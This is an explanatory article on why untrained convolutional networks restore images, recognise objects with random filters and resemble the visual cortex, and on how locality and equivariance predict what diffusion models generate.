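Only the enlarging tests include scores for a trained network, SRResNet. Bicubic enlargement, the standard formula in photo software, makes each new pixel a weighted average of its neighbours. On both sets of pictures, the untrained network closed about 40% of the gap in scores between bicubic enlargement and SRResNet. Ulyanov and colleagues write that it visually seems to close most of the gap, and the pictures may look that way, even though it closed less than half of the gap in scores.

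### Why the photograph appears before the noise

Ulyanov and colleagues had the same network copy four targets: a photograph, the photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. Its output approached the first two quickly and the last two very slowly. As in Ivan's experiment with trained recognisers, shuffling changes only the arrangement of the pixels, so the arrangement must cause the delay.

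Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020) measured the difference more closely in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*. One type of generator took more than ten times as many steps to copy noise as to copy a simple test picture resembling a brain scan. It also copied natural photographs much faster than noise, on average, across 100 pictures from ImageNet. The weights had to move much further from their starting values to reproduce noise than to reproduce a picture.

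A picture can be described as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry the broad shading. High-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next and carry fine grain. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while random noise has the same strength at every frequency.

In a very wide network, each wave is copied at its own steady rate. After τ steps, the share of wave i still missing from the output is approximately

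(1 − ησᵢ²)^τ

where η is the step size and σᵢ depends on the wave's frequency and on the filter built into the network. For the usual filters, σᵢ is large for low frequencies and falls quickly as the frequency rises. Suppose ησ² is 0.1 for a slow wave and 0.001 for a fast one.

| Steps | Slow wave copied | Fast wave copied |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

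At 50 steps, the output has nearly all of the slow wave and hardly any of the fast one. If the slow wave belongs to the photograph and the fast one is mostly noise, this is a good time to stop, because by 5,000 steps the output includes the noise too.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi proved a theorem about this. Suppose a signal of n numbers consists of only the p slowest waves, plus Gaussian noise. If the program stops at the right step, at most about 2p/n of the noise energy remains in the output. So if the signal uses the slowest 5% of the waves, at least about 90% of the noise energy is removed. The full bound has two more terms, one for any part of the signal not yet copied and one for the approximation used in the proof.

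The proof covers a two-layer network with an enormous number of channels (feature maps). Reducing the approximation term to a tenth of the signal's size requires a hundred million times n channels, times another constant, which is far more than any real network has. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi therefore also ran experiments on a four-layer network of more ordinary size. It still favoured low-frequency waves, although its behaviour no longer matched the theory exactly.

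In one of their examples, the network took as long to copy a checkerboard of alternating black and white pixels as to copy noise. The checkerboard is regular enough for a person to describe in one sentence, but the network was slow to copy it because it changes as fast as a picture can. *Deep Spectral Prior* (2025) points out that the same bias makes the network late to copy sharp edges and fine texture in real photographs, so a program that stops early enough to avoid the noise may lose some of them too.

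### A generator without learned spatial filters

Several aspects of Ulyanov's network might produce this bias, including its convolutional filters, its depth and the steps that enlarge its feature maps. In *Deep Decoder*, Heckel and Hand (2018) removed as much as they could, repeatedly checking whether the rest still worked.

Their network, the deep decoder, starts from a random array of 16 by 16 positions, with 64 or 128 numbers at each position. Each layer first mixes the numbers at each position, using the same weights everywhere and without combining different positions. It then doubles the width and height by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new position with a weighted average of its neighbours. Finally, it sets negative values to zero and rescales each channel. Repeating these steps produces a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

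The version with 64 channels has 25,536 weights for a picture of 786,432 numbers. It reproduced most of 100 ImageNet photographs slightly better than wavelets, the basis of the JPEG 2000 image format, when both were limited to the same small number of values. When both could use about four times as many values, wavelets were slightly better.

Having so few weights also limits how much noise the network can copy, however long the program runs. For a version with one layer and k channels, which enlarges n₀ positions to n pixels, Heckel and Hand prove that with high probability the network can copy at most a share

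20 · k² · log(n₀) / n

of the energy in random noise. With 16 channels, 256 starting positions and a grey picture of 512 by 512 pixels, that is about 11%. The guarantee says nothing about photographs, which the network could in principle also copy badly. Its ability to copy them well is an experimental result.

Interpolation was essential because it is the only step in which neighbouring positions affect each other. Without it, the network would copy a shuffled photograph as easily as the original. Learned spatial filters were not needed. When Heckel and Hand replaced the mixing step with 3-by-3 filters and reduced the number of channels to keep the number of weights the same, the reproduced photographs got about one decibel worse.

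Heckel and Soltanolkotabi reached a similar conclusion with networks that have more weights than the picture has pixel values. Generators with fixed interpolation filters copied pictures much faster than noise. When all the spatial filters were trainable, the advantage for pictures was only small, and it vanished as the networks grew. On 100 noisy photographs, a large deep decoder stopped early scored 28.08 decibels, compared with 25.76 for the deep image prior and 25.52 for BM3D. However, the noise was identical in all three colour channels, so a program couldn't reduce it by comparing them.

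Heckel and Hand call the deep decoder non-convolutional because it learns no spatial filters. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi call it a convolutional network with fixed filters, since interpolation applies the same small averaging filter everywhere. Either way, it has locality and weight sharing, but its locality is of a special kind that smoothly blends neighbouring values. Most recognisers shrink their feature maps instead of enlarging them, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to them.

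Individual pictures in *Deep Decoder* show the strengths and weaknesses of smooth blending. These are scores for noise removal, in decibels:

| Picture | Noisy | Deep decoder | Deep image prior | BM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | 20.6 | 29.8 | 26.1 | 26.2 |
| F16 aircraft | 20.3 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| Zebra | 21.3 | 22.5 | 24.8 | 22.8 |
| Baboon | 20.3 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 22.6 |

The deep decoder did far better on the images of the astronaut and the aircraft, which have large smooth areas. It barely improved the images of the striped zebra and the baboon, whose face is covered in fine hair. Neither untrained network enlarged the baboon image better than the bicubic formula did.

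How well an untrained network restores pictures depends on more than locality and weight sharing. Ulyanov and colleagues compared networks that all had both properties. They found that deeper networks filled in missing areas much better, and that skip connections, which pass information directly between distant layers, could make the results much worse.

One result suggests that the convolutional layers may be replaceable. *Zero-shot Denoising via Neural Compression* (2025) removes noise by training a small network to compress and rebuild patches of a single noisy picture. Replacing the convolutional network with a fully connected one improved the score slightly, from 25.58 to 25.89 decibels at a high noise level. But the program still cuts the picture into small overlapping patches, runs the same network on all of them and averages the results, so locality and weight sharing now come from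 how it handles patches.

### How untrained restorers compare today

The original deep image prior is no longer among the best methods for removing artificial noise from ordinary photographs, even among those that use a single picture. *Zero-shot Denoising via Neural Compression* compared several of these methods on the 24 pictures of the Kodak set. At a moderate noise level, the deep image prior scored 28.90 decibels, the deep decoder 27.62, BM3D 29.98 and the paper's new compression method 30.60. The scores for the deep image prior and the deep decoder come from the best point in each run, which gave them an advantage.

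The gap between untrained and trained networks is smaller on real camera noise. *Net2Net* (2025) tested both on PolyU, a collection of photographs with nearly clean reference images made by averaging hundreds of shots of the same scene. The deep image prior scored 37.17 decibels, better than DnCNN, a trained network from 2017, at 36.08, but worse than two newer trained networks, Restormer at 37.66 and RIDNet at 38.57. *Net2Net* attributes the trained networks' difficulties to differences between the noise they were trained on and real camera noise. An untrained network avoids this problem because it has no training data. *Net2Net*'s own method, which combines an untrained network with a trained one, had the best score, 38.82.

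Results like these depend on when the program stops. In *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026) reconstructed an image of the inside of a walnut from X-ray measurements taken at 60 angles.

| Method | Best point in the run | Automatic stop | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 28.58 | 26.10 | 17.55 |
| Same, starting from a rough reconstruction instead of random numbers | 28.61 | 28.04 | 17.61 |
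| Deep image prior with a trained denoiser | 30.98 | 30.97 | 30.97 |

An older hand-designed method, which favours evenly shaded areas, scored 26.88 decibels. The deep image prior clearly beat that when stopped at its best point, but finding that point requires the correct image. With the automatic stopping rule, it did worse than the older method. Adding a network trained to remove noise from other pictures raised the peak by 2.4 decibels and made the stopping point almost irrelevant.

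The right moment to stop varies even between similar pictures. In *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, a tutorial on these methods, Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) ran the same network from the same random start on four noisy photographs of cats, and the best result came at a different step for each photograph.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, tested a common rule that decides when to stop based on how much the output fluctuates. On noisy photographs of buildings, its results were on average 2.75 decibels worse than stopping at the best possible point. They proposed comparing one colour channel of the output with another colour channel of the noisy photograph. The channels show nearly the same scene but have partly independent noise, so the match gets worse once the network begins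 to copy the noise. This rule lost only 0.18 decibels.

The strongest reported results for untrained networks come from medical imaging. *Analysis of Deep Image Prior and Exploiting Self-Guidance for Image Reconstruction*, a 2024 paper on magnetic resonance imaging, describes a method that adjusts the network's input along with its weights, and reports better reconstructions than the same network produced after training on a large dataset. Alkhouri and colleagues show that similar methods match or beat trained diffusion models on magnetic resonance and X-ray scans. The people who developed the untrained methods made these comparisons, and the scanner's measurements already determine much of the image. Still, the results suggest that good restoration does not always require a training set.

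### Recognising objects with random filters

Unlike image restoration, recognition requires a network to identify what is in a picture. Researchers had tried recognition with random filters well before the deep image prior.

In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues at New York University built a recogniser with two convolutional stages and tested it on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures in about a hundred categories. They left the filters at their random starting values and trained only a simple classifier on the resulting features. It classified 62.9% of new pictures correctly. When they trained the filters as well, accuracy rose to 64.7%, or to 65.5% if they first trained the filters on unlabelled pictures.

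That small difference depended on the processing after each set of filters, where the network dropped the signs of the responses, evened out local contrast and averaged neighbouring values. With only the averaging, accuracy fell to about 9% with random filters and about 30% with trained ones. The network still had locality and weight sharing, so the usefulness of its random features depended on the two missing steps as well.

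Another reason the gap was small is that the collection had only 30 training pictures per category. On a second collection, of photographed toys, random filters did well when there were few labelled pictures, but trained filters did clearly better when there were many.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues explained in 2011 why random filters can be useful. Suppose a unit applies one random filter across a picture, squares the responses and adds them up. By chance, the filter contains some frequencies more strongly than others. The total is largest for a striped pattern at the filter's strongest frequency, and sliding the stripes sideways doesn't change it, apart from effects at the borders. So even without training, the unit responds to a particular pattern and tolerates shifts, as Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells do. Saxe and colleagues also found that, although training improved the results, architectures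 that did well with random weights tended to do well after training, so researchers could use quick tests with random weights to choose between designs.

In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues experimented with much deeper networks. They froze every filter at its random values and trained only two numbers per channel, one that scales the channel's output and one that shifts it. A very deep network trained this way classified 82% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. On ImageNet, the correct category was among the five best guesses for only 32% of pictures. Fully trained networks of the same general type score above 90% on both measures.

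Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper also froze the spatial filters in 2023, but let the network learn how to combine their outputs. With 3-by-3 filters, this reduced accuracy only slightly. A 3-by-3 filter has only nine weights, and nine random filters can almost always be combined to make any other filter of that size. The network can therefore learn filters indirectly by learning the combinations, so the result is not strong evidence that filters needn't be learned. Training the filters gave a bigger advantage when they were larger, as larger filters need many more random ones to build from.

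All these recognisers learned from labels at some stage. Without a trained classifier, random features can't connect a picture to the word "lamp". If someone swapped the labels for lamps and chairs before training, the same features would work equally well. The experiments show that random convolutional features keep enough information about the picture for a classifier to learn from, and that they put it in a convenient form.

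### Textures and missing faces

Random filters also capture textures. In 2016 Ivan Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues passed a picture of a texture, such as pebbles, through a single layer of random filters. For each pair of feature maps, they measured how strongly the two responded together, on average, across the whole picture. They then started from noise and adjusted its pixels until it gave the same averages. Some of the textures looked as good as those from the best method of the time, which used a deep network trained on photographs. But the textures made with random filters varied less from one attempt to the next.

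The method suits textures because averaging over all positions keeps the features that repeat but discards their locations. Losing the locations matters little for pebbles, which can go almost anywhere, but it matters for a portrait, where the eyes have to be in the right place.

The deep image prior also relies on repetition. Ulyanov and colleagues found that it fills large holes by continuing textures from the surrounding picture, and some results were comparable to those of a network trained for the job. But they didn't expect it to work for what they call "highly-semantical" holes, such as a missing part of a face. If the hole covers the mouth, the rest of the photograph has no mouth to copy. They note a similar limit in enlarging pictures, where some trained networks invent plausible fine detail that an untrained one can't supply.

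*Deep Decoder* describes the same limit in terms of what the network's layers do. They turn random numbers into a picture through closer and closer approximations, rather than assembling edges into corners and corners into objects, as the layers of a network trained to recognise images are often thought to do.

In another experiment, Ulyanov and colleagues recorded how a trained AlexNet responded to a photograph, then adjusted an untrained generator until its output produced the same responses in AlexNet. Even when they matched only the responses of AlexNet's later layers, people could often still recognise the object in the generated picture. Using a simpler smoothness rule instead of the generator gave much noisier pictures. The untrained generator made the picture look natural, but everything that identified the object came from AlexNet's responses to the original photograph.

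## Comparing untrained networks with the visual cortex

Neuroscientists also use untrained networks to test whether a network's units respond to pictures in the same way as the visual cortex. The basic layout of convolutional networks comes from Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats, so some resemblance would not be surprising. Trained networks are among the best predictors of activity in the higher visual areas of monkeys and humans. If untrained networks predict that activity equally well, the architecture probably explains most of the resemblance.

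In these experiments, people or monkeys look at hundreds or thousands of pictures while researchers record their brain activity. Electrodes can record single neurons in monkeys. Most human studies use fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. The researchers then run the same pictures through a network and compare its activity with the recordings. They often do this separately for V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and for later areas that respond to whole objects.

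### Two measures of resemblance

A fitted linear readout predicts the response of each voxel or neuron from the activity of the network's units. For one voxel, a common version called ridge regression looks for the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here y lists the voxel's response to each picture, X holds the activity of every unit for each picture, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The penalty helps keep the readout from fitting noise. Researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures, then measure how well the predictions for the remaining pictures correlate with the voxel's actual responses.

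Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with the brain without fitting one to the other. For every pair of pictures, it calculates how different the network's two patterns of activity are, usually as 1 minus their correlation. With 720 pictures, this gives a list of 258,840 distances. A second list comes from the brain recordings, and the score is the rank correlation between the two lists. The score is high if pictures that produce similar activity in the network also produce similar activity in the brain.

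The two measures can disagree because a readout can give some units large weights and ignore others, whereas RSA uses the network's activity without reweighting it. Suppose ten of a network's thousand units closely track a voxel's response and the rest respond to something irrelevant. A readout fitted on enough pictures can give the ten useful units most of the weight, but the other 990 will dominate the distances in RSA.

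A high score on either measure doesn't mean that any single unit behaves like a neuron. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, point out that neither measure is affected by rotations, which replace each unit's activity with a mixture of all the units' activity while preserving the distances between pictures. The readout also learns from brain recordings, so even an "untrained" network benefits somewhat from data, as random filters do when researchers train a classifier on top of them.

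### Wide networks with random weights

Early evidence for untrained networks includes *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled*, a 2020 paper by Anna Truzzi and Rhodri Cusack that compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet with the human brain. The best-known study is *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, by Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It tested how well many untrained networks could predict brain recordings from monkeys and humans.

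The researchers used pooling to shrink the convolutional networks' feature maps and greatly increased the number of channels. Networks with both changes came "strikingly close" to classic pretrained models, according to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*. These networks matched the monkey recordings much better than they matched activity in the human brain's higher visual areas.

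Adding channels gives the readout more random features to combine, but the number of features can't fully explain why a convolutional network's predictions improve. Similar changes did little for untrained transformers and fully connected networks, or for convolutional networks that the researchers had deliberately impaired. Something about convolution must therefore make the extra features useful. This is the study's best evidence for a structural explanation, and it is stronger than a comparison with one pretrained network.

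The university's press release presented the result more broadly, as a challenge to the AI industry's reliance on huge amounts of training data. In it, Bonner suggested that starting with the right blueprint could greatly speed up learning. That may be true, but a network can predict brain recordings well without learning new tasks any faster. In a commentary in the same journal, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) claim more modestly that structure alone "can help to explain" the match between brains and models.

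*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that match the brain well. With random weights, the networks it found outscored even pretrained classifiers on both the readout and RSA. But the search used brain scores to choose between architectures, so the wiring was fitted to brain data even though the weights were random. The result shows that the choice of architecture matters a lot, but a convolutional network designed without brain data may not do nearly as well.

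### A disputed advantage in V1

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, went further and reported that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one. The small network had three convolutional layers, and the brain recordings came from three people who had looked at 720 photographs of objects. Training on CIFAR-10 raised the network's accuracy from chance level to 75%, but under RSA the untrained network scored 0.053 for V1 and the trained one only 0.022. In LOC, an area that responds to objects, the trained network scored higher, at 0.008 against −0.003.

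These scores are all very low, partly because the recordings were noisy. When Leutenegger compared each person's V1 distances with those of the other two people, the average score was 0.051. A model that used only one number per photograph, its brightness, scored 0.054. The untrained network's lead also disappeared when both networks received the photographs at 32 pixels across, the size used in training, instead of 224.

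*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) also applied RSA to 720 object pictures and recordings from three people. It reported that a single pass through the training data lowered the V1 score by 25% to 90%, depending on the learning rule.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the advantage to how the brain recordings had been prepared. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to almost any picture, so researchers usually subtract each voxel's average response. For the April paper, Leutenegger had used the average over all the recording sessions. But each person had seen the 720 photographs in just one session, when the averages were somewhat different, so part of the same pattern of differences between voxels remained in every response.

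A small invented example shows why this matters for RSA. Suppose three voxels have average responses of 25, 15 and 5 during a session.

| Picture | Responses as recorded | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29, 13, 3 | 4, −2, −2 |
| B | 23, 13, 9 | −2, −2, 4 |
| C | 27, 17, 1 | 2, 2, −4 |

After the subtraction, A is closer to C (a distance of 0.5) than to B (1.5). Before the subtraction, all three pictures produce a pattern that falls from left to right, so every distance is tiny, and A is closer to B (0.006) than to C (0.035). A fitted readout doesn't have this problem because it includes a constant for each voxel, which absorbs the average.

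Leutenegger then repeated the comparison with the Natural Scenes Dataset, a larger collection of recordings from eight people. The table gives the untrained network's V1 score minus the trained network's, so a positive number means the untrained network scored higher.

| Analysis | Three people, 720 photographs | Eight people, 515 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, voxel averages left in | +0.100 | +0.116 |
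| RSA, averages over all sessions subtracted | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| RSA, averages for each session subtracted | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| Fitted readout | −0.043 | −0.054 |

Before looking at the unprocessed recordings in the larger dataset, Leutenegger predicted that leaving the averages in would make the untrained network look better. The prediction held for all eight people, which is much stronger evidence than an explanation found after the fact.

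With the averages left in, the distances depend mainly on how strongly each picture excites V1 as a whole, which tends to increase with contrast. The untrained network's distances also depend more on overall response strength than the trained network's do. When Leutenegger removed this effect from both the network and the brain data, the untrained network's lead of 0.116 in the larger dataset became a deficit of 0.009.

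Some of the results remain unexplained. Leutenegger tried 28 versions of RSA on the smaller dataset. The untrained network was clearly ahead in five and clearly behind in nine, and the other 14 were inconclusive. The untrained network still led when Leutenegger measured straight-line distances between patterns, which don't depend on the voxel averages, but not in the larger dataset. Of the 88 predictions Leutenegger wrote down in advance, 24 failed. Even so, the trained network did better with the fitted readout in both datasets, and the April paper now carries a note that its central result is not robust.

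The reanalysis weakens the claim that training makes a network less like V1, but it doesn't overturn the Johns Hopkins result. Kazemian and colleagues relied on fitted predictions, which voxel averages don't affect. Their claim is also about very wide networks, and the layer Leutenegger compared with V1 had only 32 channels.

### What training adds in different areas

Trained networks outperform untrained ones more clearly in the higher visual areas. Marvi and colleagues compared AlexNet, with and without training on ImageNet, to recordings from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They looked at three pathways through the visual cortex, using the output of AlexNet's last pooling layer and a linear readout.

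| Pathway | Main role | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral | Recognising objects | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Lateral | Motion and social information | 0.096 | 0.179 |
| Dorsal | Guiding actions | 0.120 | 0.232 |

The untrained network reached about half the trained network's score in each pathway. Marvi and colleagues found that the main components of activity in untrained networks seemed to follow simple visual features, while those in trained networks often responded to categories such as faces or scenes. The two networks may therefore be predicting different parts of the brain's response, so the scores don't show that architecture accounts for half of the resemblance.

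The trained network's similar scores across the pathways are also misleading. Marvi and colleagues developed another measure, which tests whether the pictures that most strongly activate the same component in the brain also most strongly activate the same component in the network. On this measure, the trained AlexNet scored 0.187 for the ventral pathway but only 0.047 for the lateral and 0.058 for the dorsal, close to the level of an untrained network. So training on object recognition seems to make the network resemble mainly the pathway that recognises objects.

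Ordinary training makes less difference in V1. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, used recordings of 102 single neurons in the V1 of macaque monkeys viewing textures and matching patterns of noise. Training AlexNet to label photographs improved its predictions of the neurons' responses only modestly over random weights. Training it to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input helped considerably more. How much learning helps in V1 therefore depends on the training goal.

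Yerxa and colleagues also limited how many of the network's units the readout could use to predict each neuron. The trained network did well with few units, but the random one narrowed the gap only when the readout could combine hundreds. A random network may contain the necessary information, but it is spread across so many units that much of the fit depends on how the readout combines them. Wide untrained networks may similarly benefit from having many units when researchers score them with an unrestricted readout.

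In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate the effects of the model, its training and its data. They trained several DINOv3 transformers and used a linear readout to predict fMRI recordings. Averaged over the brain, the largest model's score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of the training, which was already around 800 million images. Predictions improved earlier in training for V1 than for areas further from it.

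Model size had a much smaller effect. In a separate comparison of trained models, the smallest, with 21 million weights, scored 0.096 and one with 1.1 billion scored 0.107. Raugel and colleagues also trained three identical networks on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope images of cells. All three came to resemble the brain more closely, but the one trained on everyday photographs did best, even in V1.

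Their experiments varied the size of a transformer, so they can't show what locality and weight sharing contribute. The researchers also compared trained and untrained versions of seven other models, including convolutional networks, and the trained versions consistently scored higher. Scores varied widely between architectures before training and less afterward. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, likewise found that nine different networks predicted activity in a high-level human visual area well after training and fitting. A trained convolutional network's resemblance to the brain is therefore weak evidence for the importance of convolution, because networks with other architectures can resemble the brain to a similar degree.

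### When brightness and contrast are enough

Leutenegger's November paper also tested a model with no network. The model divides each photograph into a grid and records the average brightness and local contrast in every cell, so a four-by-four grid gives 32 numbers. With the fitted readout, these numbers predicted V1 in the eight-person dataset better than either network, scoring 0.417 against 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. The simple model also beat every network tested with this readout in the smaller dataset, but it did worse than both the trained and the untrained network in an area that responds to objects.

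An untrained convolutional network applies random filters to small patches of an image, so its outputs inevitably contain information about local brightness and contrast. That information alone could earn the network a good score for V1, even if it shares nothing more specific with the brain. When Leutenegger gave the readout both the network's activity and the brightness and contrast values, its predictions were no better overall than with brightness and contrast alone. The network may still have had something to add, because the combined readout may not have weighted the two sources well. Even so, a good V1 score is poor evidence for a structural explanation unless the network also beats a simple model such as one based on brightness and contrast.

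Kazemian and colleagues' comparison between architectures is more informative because all of their networks received pictures with the same brightness and contrast. Brightness and contrast explain less of the activity in higher visual areas, so those areas are a better place to look for an effect of structure. But the untrained networks in the Johns Hopkins study matched human recordings less well there, and those are also the areas where trained networks most clearly outperform untrained ones.

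The best model of V1 in Yerxa and colleagues' tests was also simpler than a trained network, and it substantially outperformed all the trained networks. It used hand-designed filters that respond to edges and stripes at particular angles and scales, followed by steps that imitate Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. The model applies its filters across the whole image, so it has locality and weight sharing, but so does AlexNet with random weights, which did much worse. The difference must come from something else, probably in large part from the filters' values, which people chose using what they knew about vision. *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* describes a convolutional model that learns only how to combine predefined filters and rivals a pretrained network at predicting human brain activity.

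Even a close match wouldn't show that the brain uses convolution. *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) argues that weight sharing and feature maps only crudely approximate the layout of the visual cortex. V1, for example, devotes far more tissue to the centre of gaze than to the edges of the visual field, whereas a convolutional layer treats every part of a picture alike. A network that matches the brain well can also be bad at recognition. The untrained network in Leutenegger's April paper had the highest V1 score of the networks tested, but it classified CIFAR-10 pictures no better than chance.

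## Predicting what an image generator will produce from its structure

Predicting a network's outputs is a stricter test of a structural explanation than finding that the network resembles the brain. If someone can use the architecture and training images to predict each image the network will produce, without looking at its trained weights, the explanation leaves little out.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) gives a formula, based on locality, equivariance and the training pictures, that predicts most of what small trained image generators produce. Other researchers have since disputed whether the locality in the formula comes from the networks or from the pictures.

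### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many widely used image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program takes a training picture and adds noise to it:

noisy picture = clean picture + σ × noise

The noise is an independent random number for each pixel, and σ sets its strength. Many versions also shrink the clean picture as the noise grows, which changes the formulas only slightly. The network receives the noisy picture, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the clean picture. Training repeats this for all the training pictures at many noise levels.

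To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. It uses the network to estimate a clean picture, moves a small step towards that estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until no noise is left. In the version that Kamb and Ganguli mainly use, only the starting noise is random, so it determines the final picture. Researchers can therefore give a network and a formula the same noise and compare the two results pixel by pixel.

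It is surprising that this procedure produces anything new. The output with the smallest average squared error is an average of all the clean pictures that the noisy one could have come from, with the more probable ones counting for more. For a finite training set, this average has an exact formula:

ideal output = Σ sᵢ xᵢ, where sᵢ ∝ exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here z is the noisy picture, xᵢ is a training picture, and sᵢ is that picture's share of the average. The shares add up to 1, and training pictures closer to z have larger shares. Each step towards the average brings z closer to some training pictures than to others. Their shares then grow, which pulls z further towards them. Eventually one picture's share is nearly 1, and the program produces a copy of that picture.

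A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training pictures. Real models make new pictures, so they must do the task imperfectly in some useful way.

### Adding locality and weight sharing

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under the constraints of a convolutional network. They began with locality, which means that each output pixel can depend only on a patch of the noisy picture around it. The formula stays almost the same, but each pixel now has its own set of shares, based only on how well its patch matches the patch in the same position in each training picture.

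A small example shows what this changes. Take two training pictures, each a row of eight pixels, one all black (−1) and one all white (1). For these two pictures, the best output for a pixel simplifies to tanh(S/σ²), where S is the sum of the noisy values the network may use and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With σ² = 0.5, one noisy row gives these results:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
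|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy row | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Ideal denoiser | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Patches of three pixels | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.54 | −0.83 | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 |

The ideal denoiser uses the sum of the whole row, −0.5, so it moves every pixel towards black. A denoiser that uses only the three-pixel patch around each pixel (two pixels at the ends) moves the first three pixels towards white and the rest towards black. The resulting row matches neither training picture.

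Kamb and Ganguli prove that if this process settles, every pixel ends up with the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. In the example, each pixel must have the same colour as most of its patch, so black and white stretches must be at least two pixels long. There are 26 such rows of eight pixels and more than 10²⁰ of a hundred, so two training pictures are enough to generate an enormous number of new ones.

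The other constraint is equivariance, which means the same rule must apply at every position. A patch from one part of a training picture can therefore appear anywhere in a generated one. Suppose one training row is all black and the other is black except for a white pixel in third place. With locality alone, a generated row can have a white pixel only in third place. With equivariance alone, the whole row can shift, so the white pixel can be anywhere, but there is never more than one. With both constraints, a row can have several white pixels, anywhere.

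The complete formula for one pixel is

output at pixel p = Σ s(q) × (centre pixel of patch q), where s(q) ∝ exp(−‖patch of z around p − q‖² / 2σ²)

and q runs over every patch of the right size, at every position, in every training picture. For CIFAR-10, that is about 51 million patches. The program compares the noisy patch with all of them, gives the closest ones the largest shares, and averages their centre pixels. Kamb and Ganguli call the resulting pictures patch mosaics.

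Most convolutional networks also surround the picture with zeros, so that filters can run over its edges. The network can use those zeros to detect where the edge is, which slightly breaks equivariance. Kamb and Ganguli allow for this by matching corner patches only with corner patches, and patches at an edge only with others at the same distance from that edge.

### How well the formula predicts trained networks

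Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on two kinds of convolutional network. One was a small eight-layer ResNet, in which an output pixel can depend on at most a 17 by 17 patch of input pixels. The other was a U-Net, which shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them again, so an output pixel can depend on the entire picture. They trained both on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA).

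They then gave each network and the formula the same 100 samples of starting noise. For each pair of pictures they calculated r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The table shows the median for each test.

| Network and pictures | Locality and equivariance | Locality only | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, digits | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, clothing | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, photographs | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
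| ResNet, faces | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, photographs | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| U-Net, faces | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention, photographs | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

For the ResNets, the formula with both constraints reached medians of 0.94 to 0.96 on all four collections. It predicts each picture individually, which is much harder than predicting a network's average accuracy. For photographs, most of the improvement over the ideal denoiser comes from locality, and equivariance adds a little more. Neyshabur's comparison of trained recognisers on the same collection found a similar split.

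The prediction still depends partly on the trained network, because the formula needs a patch size for each noise level and Kamb and Ganguli had no way to calculate it. They ran the trained network on separate samples of noise, tried the formula with various patch sizes, and kept the size that agreed best. The patches start out large and shrink to 3 by 3 pixels by the last few steps. The formula therefore has only one fitted number per step, while the ResNet has about 3.5 million weights in its middle layers alone, but this fitting turned out to be the part of the theory most open to challenge.

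It remains unexplained why the networks matched the formula better when they removed the noise in 150 steps than in 20, even though the formula itself used 20 steps.

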